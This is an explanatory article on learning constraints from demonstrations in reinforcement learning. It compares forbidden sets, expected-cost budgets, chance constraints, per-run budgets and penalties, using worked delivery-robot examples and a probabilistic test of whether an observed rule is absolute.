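# Hard prohibitions and cost budgets in constraints learned from demonstrations

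## Constraints, costs and budgets in learning from demonstrations

Constraint learning from demonstrations, usually called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers limits on behaviour from recordings of people or agents who respect those limits. Researchers use it when a task's goal is easy to write down but its limits are not. A human driver told to minimise travel time would also obey traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by, but a machine lacks this unspoken background, as Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Some limits also change with circumstances. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging onto a highway, where cars can drive closer together in slow, dense traffic but need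 more room at speed or in bad weather.

The system can store what it learns as a set of states it must never enter, a cumulative cost that must stay within a budget, or a limit it may violate with a stated probability.

### Reward, cost and budget

Gaurav's doctoral thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (2025), explains the basic terms with the example of a delivery truck. The truck starts at a warehouse and can drive to company A, B or C, earning 5, 3 or 1 respectively after fuel. It then drives to a second warehouse, which costs 1 in fuel. The truck's location is the *state*, the choice of where to drive is the *action*, and the amount earned is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One passage from start to finish is a *run*, which papers also call a trajectory or an episode. A Markov decision process consists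 of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, which for the truck is to go to company A, for a total of 4. In reinforcement learning, the system is not given the probabilities or the rewards beforehand and has to find a good policy by trial and error.

Gaurav then adds an operating rule: the truck must never weigh more than 200 kg. It would weigh 300 kg going to A, 200 kg going to B and 100 kg going to C. The rule excludes company A, so the best choice is now B, with a total of 2.

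The standard framework for problems of this kind is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, which most of the learning literature takes from Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while the others stay under fixed limits. In reinforcement learning the main objective is usually a reward to maximise, and the problem reads

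$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\beta .$$

Here π is the policy, r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and c(s,a) is the *cost function*, which is nonnegative and is counted separately from reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The *budget* β is the largest total cost allowed, and 𝔼 is the average over all runs the policy might produce. A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own budget, though work on learning constraints mostly deals with one.

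The formula limits only the average weight, so it can allow individual overloaded trips. Suppose the truck drives to A on half its days and to C on the other half. Counting only the outward trip, its average weight is 200 kg and its average total reward is 2, the same as if it drove to B every day. This policy satisfies the formula but violates the operating rule, because the truck is overloaded every other day.

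*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller that incurs a high cost whenever the process temperature exceeds a maximum. A budget on the expected cost limits the average over many runs but still allows individual violations, so the guarantee is only statistical. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single actions can be unsafe even when the policy meets its budget in expectation. It proposes a separate limit on each action, which the system recalculates from the remaining budget and time.

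### The inverse problem

When the reward, cost function and budget are all known, finding the best policy is routine, at least in small problems. Gaurav notes that with finitely many states and actions, the problem reduces to a linear program solvable in polynomial time.

In the inverse problem, the learner has a set of demonstrations and the task's states, actions and reward, and has to infer the constraint. In Anwar and colleagues' version, the learner also has the budget, and it looks for a cost function under which the best policy would generate the same runs as the demonstrator's policy.

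They illustrate the idea with a cartoon. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and can cross by either of two bridges. The lower bridge gives the shorter route, but in the real world a lion is waiting there. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained in it takes the lower bridge and would be eaten when deployed. The demonstrator knows about the lion and takes the longer route. A learner that sees the demonstrator give up reward this way can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

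That conclusion depends on knowing the reward. If an observer sees the truck drive to B every day but doesn't know what the companies pay, either a weight limit or a customer at B who pays well could explain the choice. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is hard to say whether a demonstrated behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward, or does both. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older field that infers rewards from behaviour, already has this ambiguity. In the extreme case, as Scobee and Sastry (2019) remark in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. Adding an unknown constraint to an unknown reward allows still more combinations that fit. Some researchers try to learn both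 at once, but most methods take the reward as known and infer only the constraint.

Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption that the reward is known. They argue that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing those other things", and that the "do this" part is often easy to encode. Scobee and Sastry accept either a generic objective, such as reaching the goal in the least time or with the least energy, or a reward learned before the constraint existed. In one of their experiments, they fitted a reward to recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect an obstacle that had appeared in it.

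Under this assumption, however, any error in the reward can lead the learner to infer a false constraint. If company A pays 2 but the learner believes it pays 5, the driver goes to B because it pays more, and the learner infers a weight limit that does not exist.

Even with a correct reward, the constraint remains partly ambiguous. Every weight limit from 200 kg to just under 300 kg sends the truck to B, so demonstrations of this one task cannot distinguish between them. With a limit of 300 kg or more, the truck would go to A, just as it would with no limit. A constraint is *binding* when it changes the demonstrator's behaviour by ruling out an option with more reward, and behaviour gives direct evidence only of binding constraints. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with a map on which three different forbidden regions each explain the same path. Gaurav looks for *a* constraint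 that explains the demonstrations, without claiming that it must be the one the demonstrator had in mind.

### What a learned constraint has to specify

The possible forms of a constraint differ in what the constraint counts, how much of it is allowed, and which runs the limit has to hold over.

A constraint can limit single events or a quantity that accumulates. Scobee and Sastry describe a generic model of a car with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The speed limit on a particular road rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a particular engine rules out every acceleration above 4 m/s². One moment at 120 km/h breaks the speed limit, however slowly the car travels for the rest of the trip. A rule from Gaurav and colleagues, "do not use more than 3 units of energy", limits a total. A series of actions can break it even if no single action does.

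The budget may be zero or positive. A state can be forbidden by giving it a cost of 1 and setting the budget to zero. Because costs are never negative, the average cost can be zero only if every run has a cost of zero, ignoring runs of probability zero. A zero budget therefore has the same effect whether it limits the average cost or the cost of each run.

When the budget is positive, the form of the constraint makes a large difference. Suppose three runs under the energy rule use 1, 4 and 4 units, and the budget is 3. A *per-run budget* requires every run to stay within the limit, so two of these runs break it. An *expected-cost constraint* limits only the average, which is exactly 3, so the three runs together comply. A *chance constraint* requires at least a share δ of runs to stay within the limit. One of the three does, which is enough if δ is 30% but not if δ is 50%.

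A *penalty*, by contrast, multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. It has no budget, so it sets no limit in any of the senses above. The system breaks the rule whenever the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

### The meanings of "hard" and "soft"

From 2018 to 2021 researchers mostly worked on *forbidden sets*, the states or state-action pairs that the system may never enter. Chou and colleagues (2018) sampled runs that would have earned more than the demonstrator's, and reasoned that those runs must include something forbidden that the demonstrator avoided. Scobee and Sastry then ranked the candidate constraints by how likely they make the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues used a neural network to extend the approach to continuous states and actions. In 2022 Gaurav and colleagues objected that the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to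 zero when chance affects the outcome of an action. They offered what they believed to be the first method for learning a cost function that is bounded on average, as in a constrained MDP. Between 2023 and 2025 researchers began to target chance constraints specifically. Gaurav's thesis presents a method for learning one directly and compares the result with an uncertainty-aware method from 2024. Work on the wider problem continues, for example in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026).

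Authors kept the words "hard" and "soft" but used them to mean different things. Anwar and colleagues call a constraint hard when the budget is zero, which means the policy may never visit a state-action pair with a cost. They call it soft when the budget is above zero, and the policy may then visit such pairs as long as the expected total cost stays within the budget. Liu and colleagues generalise this slightly in their survey, where a constraint is hard if the budget equals the lowest cost that any run can have, which earlier work commonly sets to zero, and soft if the budget is higher.

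Gaurav and colleagues call a limit, such as the energy rule's 3 units, hard if each run must stay within it and soft if only the average must. The thesis keeps this usage and states explicitly that a hard constraint can be either a forbidden set or a total that must stay within its budget in every run.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) also treats a constraint with a budget of zero as hard, but its soft constraints have penalties instead of budgets. The agent tries to keep the sum of these penalties low. In the paper's test grids, each horizontal or vertical step subtracts 4 from the agent's total, reaching the goal adds 10, and breaking a constraint subtracts 50. Leaving discounting and chance aside, an agent that maximises its total would take twelve extra steps (a loss of 48) to avoid one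 violation, but it would break the constraint if avoiding it took thirteen (a loss of 52).

| Work | "Hard" | "Soft" |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Budget of zero, equivalent to a forbidden set | Positive budget on expected cost |
| Liu and colleagues | Budget equal to the lowest possible cost, usually zero | Any higher budget on expected cost |
| Gaurav and colleagues | Limit holds in every run | Limit holds on average |
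| Gaurav | Forbidden set or per-run budget | Expected-cost constraint |
| Glazier and colleagues | Budget of zero | Penalty to minimise, with no budget |

Per-run budgets are the most difficult to classify. A rule that no run may use more than 3 units of energy counts as a hard constraint in Gaurav's thesis, although its budget is well above zero. It doesn't fit the scheme of Anwar and colleagues, where a positive budget always refers to an average. The term "soft" covers both expected-cost constraints and penalties, but only an expected-cost constraint gives an auditor a number against which to check the average cost of a system's runs.

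## Forbidden states, cost budgets and chance limits compared

Authors disagree about what "hard" and "soft" mean, so comparing constraints by their formulas is safer. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) does this for constraints that designers specify. It describes seven common formulations and proves which ones can replace which others. The proofs concern the set of policies that a constraint permits, so they also hold for constraints learned from demonstrations.

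### The formulas

Let R and C be the total reward and total cost of one run:

$$R=\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t),\qquad C=\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t).$$

Both can vary from run to run, because the policy and the environment may involve chance. ℙ_π and 𝔼_π denote probabilities and averages over runs of policy π. Except with the penalty, the planner maximizes average reward among the policies that satisfy the constraint.

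A forbidden set U requires

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)=0,$$

which means that the policy never enters a state in U. Wachi and colleagues' survey starts from a more general version, which limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states. With a limit of zero, it becomes a forbidden set.

An expected-cost constraint requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le\beta,$$

which limits only the average total cost.

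A per-run budget requires

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C\le\beta)=1,$$

so every run must stay within the budget.

A chance constraint requires

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C\le\beta)\ge\delta,$$

so at least a share δ of runs must stay within the limit. With δ = 1 it becomes a per-run budget. The letter needs care, because Gaurav uses δ for the share of runs that must comply, while Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use it for the share that may fail. A δ of 0.1 is a very weak requirement in Gaurav's notation and a fairly strict one in theirs.

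Often the concern is whether a run enters an unsafe state at all. With a cost of 1 for those states and a budget of zero, as before, the chance constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\le 1-\delta.$$

Control engineers call this a *joint* chance constraint, because one probability covers all the steps of a run. A *stage-wise* constraint limits the probability at each step separately, which is much weaker. If a system has an independent 10% chance of failing at each of ten steps, about 65% of its runs will include a failure. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a guarantee over the whole run is generally more meaningful for tasks of finite length. For tasks that never end, engineers often use stage-wise constraints, because under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is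 zero.

A penalty changes the objective instead of restricting the policies:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R-\lambda C].$$

Here λ is the price of one unit of cost.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 but spends four steps in a restricted zone, at a cost of 1 per step. The detour earns 6 and has a cost of 0. There is no discounting, and the robot may pick its route at random at the start of each run. If it takes the short route in a fraction p of its runs, its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its average cost is 4p.

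If the zone is a forbidden set, p must be zero and the robot earns a reward of 6. A budget of 1 on expected cost requires 4p ≤ 1, so the robot crosses the zone in 25% of its runs and earns 7 on average. If no more than 10% of runs may enter the zone, p can be at most 0.1 and the average reward is 6.4. A per-run budget of 1 rules out the short route, because any crossing costs 4.

With a penalty, the short route is worth 10 − 4λ and the detour is still worth 6. The robot therefore always crosses when λ is below 1 and never crosses when it is above 1. At exactly λ = 1, both routes are worth 6, and any mixture of them is equally good.

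| Constraint | Runs that cross | Average reward | Average cost | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden set | 0% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-run budget of 1 | 0% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 10% of runs may enter | 10% | 6.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Expected budget of 1 | 25% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Penalty, λ above 1 | 0% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ below 1 | 100% | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Under an expected budget of 1, three quarters of the runs have a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 4. The average reward rises by one unit for each unit added to this budget, until the budget reaches 4 and the robot always crosses. A per-run budget below 4 keeps the robot out of the zone, while a per-run budget of 4 lets it cross every time.

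The forbidden set and the per-run budget give the same result here only because the detour never enters the zone. If the floor is slippery and the robot slides into the zone for a single step in one run in a hundred on the detour, no policy satisfies the forbidden set. The detour still satisfies the per-run budget of 1, because a slip has a cost of exactly 1.

In this example, the robot earns more by randomising under both the chance limit and the expected budget. If it had to use the same route every time, it would take the detour under either constraint and earn 6. Schmid and colleagues prove that, for joint chance constraints over a finite task, a planner can build an optimal policy by randomly choosing one of two deterministic policies at the start and following it throughout. Here, the robot would choose the short route with probability 10% and the detour with probability 90%.

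A chance constraint does not require violations to be spread evenly, as they are with a coin toss. Suppose repairs make the detour extremely slow on one day in ten. The robot can then earn the most reward by crossing the zone on exactly those days. It stays within its 10% allowance, even though it is certain to enter the zone on a repair day. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications, because the optimal policy may choose an action that is likely to be unsafe when every safe action greatly reduces the reward.

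### Penalties and expected budgets

A policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under an expected budget equal to its average cost, because any policy that earned more reward at the same or lower cost would also do better under the penalty. For the robot, a penalty below 1 gives the best policy for a budget of 4, and a penalty above 1 gives the best policy for a budget of zero.

No value of λ makes crossing in 25% of runs the robot's only optimal policy. At λ = 1 this policy is optimal, but so are always crossing and never crossing. Replacing a budget with a fixed penalty therefore gives up control over how much cost the system incurs.

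This also causes trouble for the Lagrangian method, a standard way of solving problems with an expected budget. It raises λ while the average cost is over budget and lowers λ while the cost is under budget. With λ slightly below 1, the robot always crosses and its average cost is 4, so λ rises. With λ slightly above 1, it never crosses and λ falls again. Gaurav reports oscillations in experiments with a Lagrangian implementation and prefers a method that charges only for average cost above the budget:

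$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-\beta\big).$$

With β = 1 and any λ above 1, the robot's best policy is to cross in exactly 25% of its runs. Gaurav calls this a penalty method, but unlike a fixed penalty per unit of cost, it keeps the budget.

### From expected visits to the chance of any visit

A policy that keeps every run within β also keeps the average within β and satisfies a chance constraint with the same limit for any δ. Expected budgets and chance constraints do not directly imply each other. For example, the robot that crosses in 25% of its runs meets an expected budget of 1 but breaks a 10% limit on entry.

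Researchers often want to replace a chance constraint with an expected one, because expected costs are easier to handle. A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. Multiplying each of these frequencies by its cost and adding up the results gives the average total cost, so an expected budget is a linear condition on the frequencies. Lu and Yi explain that this linearity makes the linear program mentioned earlier possible.

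The chance of a violation depends on more than these frequencies. Suppose one robot passes through all four cells of the zone in a quarter of its runs, and another passes through one randomly chosen cell in every run. Both visit each cell in 25% of their runs and average one cell visit per run. But the first enters the zone in 25% of its runs and the second in all of them. Chance constraints are also generally nonconvex, so a policy halfway between two permitted ones may break the limit.

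The literature reflects this difference in difficulty. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists more than twenty representative works on expected-cost constraints, compared with four on joint chance constraints and two on per-run budgets. The list is selective, but it gives some idea of which tools are available to someone who has learned a constraint.

The usual conversion relies on Boole's inequality. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) states it in words: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Let N be the number of steps that a run spends in U. Then

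$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\ \le\ \sum_t\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U)\ =\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

The equality holds because each step adds 1 to the count if the robot is in U and 0 otherwise. So if the expected number of visits is at most 1 − δ, the chance of at least one visit is also at most 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues, who credit the argument to Ono and colleagues (2015), call the constraint on expected visits a *conservative approximation* of the chance constraint. Every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint, but it excludes some policies that the chance constraint allows.

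For the robot, an expected number of visits of at most 0.1 means 4p ≤ 0.1. It may cross in only 2.5% of its runs instead of 10%, and its average reward falls from 6.4 to 6.1. The size of the loss follows from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]=\mathbb{P}_\pi(N\ge1)\times\mathbb{E}_\pi[N\mid N\ge1].$$

The expected number of visits equals the chance of entry multiplied by the average length of stay among runs that enter. If every such run spends one step in the zone, the conversion loses nothing. Here each crossing lasts four steps, so the permitted share of crossings falls to a quarter.

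A limit on the chance of entering the zone does not imply the same limit on the expected number of visits, because it does not restrict what happens after entry. If one run in ten enters the zone and stays for 100 steps, the chance of entry is 10%, but the expected number of visits is 10. Schmid and colleagues show that an optimal policy needs a yes-or-no memory of whether the run has already been unsafe. After a run has been unsafe, nothing the system does can make it safe again, so the policy optimizes its main objective for the rest of the run without avoiding unsafe states.

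Engineers also use Boole's inequality to divide a total risk allowance among the steps. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* gives each step its own chance limit, with the limits adding up to no more than the total. A 10% allowance over the robot's four steps in the zone might become 2.5% per step. An uneven division would not help, because the robot is in the zone for either all four steps or none, so the smallest limit determines how often it can cross.

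The loss comes from treating the steps as if their violations never overlapped. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) discusses a planner that uses this conversion and describes it as conservative because it neglects correlations. Schmid and colleagues add that the approximation is especially conservative over long tasks. This fits the identity above when a run that has entered the zone can stay there longer in a longer task.

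The conversion also requires undiscounted visits. Suppose 20% of runs enter the zone for one step at time 10, and γ is 0.9. Each visit then counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the expected discounted number of visits is about 0.07, which meets a threshold of 0.1 even though the chance of entry is twice the permitted 10%. The 2024 survey states that γ must be 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the same result without this condition, but its proof uses the undiscounted sum.

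### From an average total to a chance limit

Boole's inequality deals with visits to unsafe states. For a general cost function, where a run may have a small cost and still comply, Gaurav proves a similar result:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le\beta(1-\delta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathbb{P}_\pi(C\le\beta)\ge\delta.$$

To see why, take any positive β. Runs that cost more than β contribute more than β each to the average, and the other runs contribute at least zero. The average is therefore at least β times the share of runs that exceed the limit:

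$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C>\beta)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]}{\beta}.$$

If the average is at most β(1 − δ), the right-hand side is at most 1 − δ, so the chance constraint holds. The thesis attributes this inequality to Chebyshev, but most textbooks call it Markov's inequality. It requires nonnegative costs, since a run with a negative cost could offset a high-cost run in the average.

Suppose 90% of the robot's runs must cost no more than 1. The converted budget is an average cost of 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, which again allows the robot to cross in 2.5% of its runs. Boole's inequality gives the same result because, when the cost counts visits, both arguments reduce to the fact that the chance of at least one visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits.

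The converted budget depends on how the designer writes the limit. Since every crossing costs 4, "at most 3 in 90% of runs" permits the same policies as "at most 1 in 90% of runs". But a limit of 3 gives a converted budget of 0.3, which allows crossings in 7.5% of runs and an average reward of 6.3. The converted budget matches the original limit most closely when runs cost either nothing or only slightly more than the limit.

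The conversion can also exclude policies that never violate the limit. If the earlier rule of using no more than 3 units of energy must hold in 90% of runs, the converted budget is 0.3 units on average. A system that uses 2 units in every run always complies with the original rule, but its average is more than six times the converted budget. As δ approaches 1, the converted budget approaches zero, so a rule that allowed moderate energy use becomes one that allows almost none. Gaurav also finds that very small budgets can make the constraint harder to learn.

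A chance constraint gives no bound on the average cost by itself, because the runs that may fail could cost any amount. If no run can cost more than some maximum M, which is at least β, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le\beta+(1-\delta)(M-\beta).$$

This bound assumes that every complying run has cost β and that each run in the remaining share, 1 − δ, has cost M. If runs last 100 steps and at most 10% of them may include any entry, β is zero and M is 100, so the bound is 10. The robot that enters in one of every ten runs and then stays for 100 steps reaches this bound. To guarantee an average of no more than one visit per run, the designer must limit entry to 1% of runs.

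### Tracking the remaining budget

A per-run budget applies to a whole run, but the system has to choose its actions one at a time. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, handle this by keeping track of how much of the budget is left, an idea they trace to earlier work in control theory. Let c_t be the cost at step t and η_t the remaining budget just before that step. Then

$$\eta_0=\beta,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

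Dividing by γ expresses the remaining amount in the units of the next step, where the same cost counts for less. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$\eta_t=\gamma^{-t}\Big(\beta-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k\Big).$$

Now require the cost of the next step to be no more than the remaining budget. Multiplying c_t ≤ η_t by γ^t and moving the sum to the left-hand side gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^k c_k\le\beta.$$

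The limit at step t therefore holds exactly when the total up to and including step t is within the budget. Because costs are never negative, this running total can only stay the same or rise. If it is within the budget at the final step T, it was within the budget at every earlier step. Hence

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^k c_k\le\beta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_t\le\eta_t\ \text{ for every }t=0,\dots,T.$$

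This is Lemma 1 in the survey by Wachi and colleagues. The sum in their printed statement stops one step too early, but their proof uses the full sum.

With a budget of 3 units of energy and no discounting, the limit on the first step is 3. If the system uses 1 unit and then 1.5, the next two limits are 2 and 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the same energy use, the three limits are 3, about 2.2 and about 0.8.

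Unlike the conversions that rely on Boole's and Markov's inequalities, this one excludes no policy that the original constraint permits, but it requires nonnegative costs. If recharging counted as a negative cost, a system might use 4 units, recover 2 and finish with a total of 2. The total would meet a limit of 3 at the end of the run but exceed it partway through. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews work on "anytime" constraints, which must hold at every step, and notes proven hardness results for them.

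The drawback of this conversion is that the limit at each step depends on the cost already incurred. An action that costs 1 is acceptable in a given corridor if 2 units of budget remain, but not if only half a unit remains. A fixed list of forbidden state-action pairs cannot express this unless the state includes the remaining budget. If it does, the per-run budget becomes a forbidden set, made up of the states in which the remaining budget is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal policy in their formulation depends on the remaining budget as well as the ordinary state.

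Under a cost budget, two demonstrations can look inconsistent if the data leave out how much of the budget was already used. A driver low on fuel may refuse a side trip they took from the same place an hour earlier. A learner given only the location might conclude that the side trip is sometimes forbidden for no reason.

Checking the limit one step at a time is also not enough to choose a good action. With a per-run budget of 1, the delivery robot could take its first step into the zone, since that step costs 1. It would then have no budget left, and every further step on the short route would exceed the limit. The robot has to plan ahead and stay out of the zone. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues identify the lack of any safe action as the biggest difficulty with limits of this kind. They give the example of a state where the remaining limit is 0.1 and every action costs 0.5. Their method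 assumes the system can use an emergency stop that returns it to its starting state.

Tracking the remaining budget also helps with chance constraints. Lu and Yi calculate the probability of exceeding the budget from the current state s, the remaining budget b and the time t. In simplified form, without discounting and for a policy that chooses action a,

$$q_t(s,b)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-c(s,a)\big),$$

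where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′. At the end of the run, q is 1 if the remaining budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from the end gives the violation probability for the whole run.

Suppose a robot has two steps left, and each costs 1 with probability 20%, independently of the other. If 1 unit of budget remains, the robot exceeds it only when both steps have a cost, which has a probability of 4%. If no budget remains, one such step is enough, and the probability is 36%. A policy that ignored past costs would treat these two situations the same way.

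For an expected budget, the corresponding limit in the survey applies to averages, requiring 𝔼_π[c_t] ≤ 𝔼_π[η_t] at every step. This limit depends on the policy but not on the costs incurred in any particular run. The designer therefore cannot replace the budget with a fixed schedule of limits without excluding some permitted policies. For example, an expected budget of 1 over four steps could become a limit of 0.25 per step. That schedule would allow the robot to cross in a quarter of its runs, but it would rule out a policy that incurs an average cost of 1 on the first step and none afterwards, even though that policy meets the budget.

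## Telling an absolute rule from a tolerated cost

A robot that never enters a restricted zone may be obeying an absolute rule or staying well within a cost budget, or it may have had no reason to go there. Most methods for fitting constraints assume one of these explanations, so whoever chooses the method should inspect the demonstrations first.

### What the demonstrator stood to gain

Demonstrations that never break a supposed rule are weak evidence for it unless breaking it would have earned more reward. A simple check is to solve the task with the known reward and no constraint, and see whether the best policy enters the states that the demonstrator avoided. On the map from Liu and colleagues, only one of the three rival forbidden regions explains why the demonstrator takes extra steps. The other two barely affect its path, so the path is little evidence for them.

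Demonstrators are rarely perfect planners, and researchers often model them as *noisily rational*. In this model the probability of a run is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so better runs are more likely but worse ones still happen. The delivery robot earns 10 by crossing the zone and 6 by taking the detour. If no rule protected the zone, it would cross with probability

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{6}}\approx 0.982.$$

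One clean run therefore has a probability of 1.8% without a rule and 100% with an absolute one. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 98% sure that something keeps the robot out.

If the route through the zone has a reward of only 2, the robot would take the detour in 98.2% of its runs even without a rule. Fifty clean runs then raise the probability of a rule from 50% to only about 71%, less than a single clean run did when the reward for crossing was high. If the demonstrator always took the best route, the fifty runs would not change the probability at all.

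Even the 98% is evidence only that some rule exists, not that the rule is a ban. With a penalty of 3 per step in the zone, a noisily rational robot would enter it in only about one run in 3,000, so a handful of demonstrations cannot distinguish such a penalty from a ban.

### How many clean runs there are

Suppose the demonstrator breaks the rule in a share p of runs, independently from run to run. The probability of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

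$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With n = 50, the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.02, or about 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one dataset in twenty would come out clean. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean runs needed for a chosen bound:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a bound of 0.1%, this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so 2,995 clean runs are needed. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bounds and is easier to remember.

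| Upper bound on the violation rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Published experiments tend to fall near the top of this table. Gaurav uses 50 runs per dataset in the synthetic experiments, about 100 recordings for a highway car-following task, and about 1,000 for lane changes. If every recording were clean, the bounds for the two driving datasets would be about 3% and 0.3%.

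The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that each one offered a real opportunity to break the rule. Fifty trips by one driver on the same quiet road may provide far fewer than fifty independent observations. Runs in which breaking the rule would have lost reward should be left out of n, or at least counted separately. Steps within a run can't replace additional runs, because a driver who has decided to respect a limit will usually respect it for the whole trip.

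No number of clean runs brings the bound to zero, so the probability of an absolute rule depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose an absolute rule starts at even odds against a demonstrator who violates at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the probability of fifty clean runs is 1/51, so after fifty clean runs the absolute rule has a probability of 98%. If the alternative is instead a demonstrator known to violate in 1% of runs, who would produce fifty clean runs about 61% of the time, the absolute rule reaches only 62%.

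Fifty clean runs are thus strong evidence against a loose tolerance but very weak evidence against a tight one. If a violation would be serious, the demonstrations alone will rarely justify choosing between "never" and "once in a thousand runs".

### What an occasional violation can mean

Suppose instead that the robot crosses the zone in 25% of its runs. This is the best policy under an expected budget of 1, as in the earlier example, and also under a rule that allows at most 25% of runs to enter the zone. Or the zone could be strictly off limits, and the robot's operator could have broken the rule by mistake in a quarter of the runs.

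A penalty can also produce the same behaviour. If a noisily rational demonstrator pays λ per step in the zone, the probability of each route is proportional to exp(reward − λ·cost). The observed frequencies then fix the penalty:

$$\frac{P(\text{short route})}{P(\text{detour})}=\frac{e^{10-4\lambda}}{e^{6}}=e^{4-4\lambda}=\frac{0.25}{0.75}=\frac13,$$

$$\lambda=1+\frac{\ln 3}{4}\approx 1.27.$$

This value depends on how noisy the demonstrator is. If the exponent is multiplied by a factor b, where a larger b means fewer mistakes, the penalty becomes 1 + ln 3/(4b). That gives 1.03 for a careful demonstrator with b = 10 and 1.55 for a careless one with b = 0.5. The crossing rate in a single task cannot determine both b and the penalty, and many studies set b to 1.

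The 25% estimate is uncertain because the dataset is small. Five crossings in twenty runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49% for the long-run rate.

Methods that look for forbidden states do not allow for lapses. Scobee and Sastry require every demonstration to respect a constraint perfectly, and acknowledge that their method may otherwise learn a less restrictive set of constraints. If people occasionally break a genuine rule, collecting more demonstrations therefore makes the method more likely to discard it, unless someone removes the lapses first. For example, if people break the rule in 1% of runs, a dataset of 20 runs has an 82% chance of containing no violations, but a dataset of 300 runs has only a 5% chance.

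Some violations happen because of randomness in the environment, so the demonstrator's actions matter as much as the states they lead to. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, give each forbidden state a risk threshold. An action is allowed if its probability of leading into that state is no higher than the threshold, and the method picks the lowest threshold that rules out none of the demonstrations. For example, if a robot on a grid can move in eight directions, and 10% of its moves go in one of the seven unintended directions at random, a move past a forbidden cell has about a 1.4% chance of ending in it. A threshold of 1.4% allows that move but still excludes moves aimed at the cell. But if one demonstrator steers into the cell on purpose, the threshold has to rise to allow that move too, and the constraint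 then rules out almost nothing.

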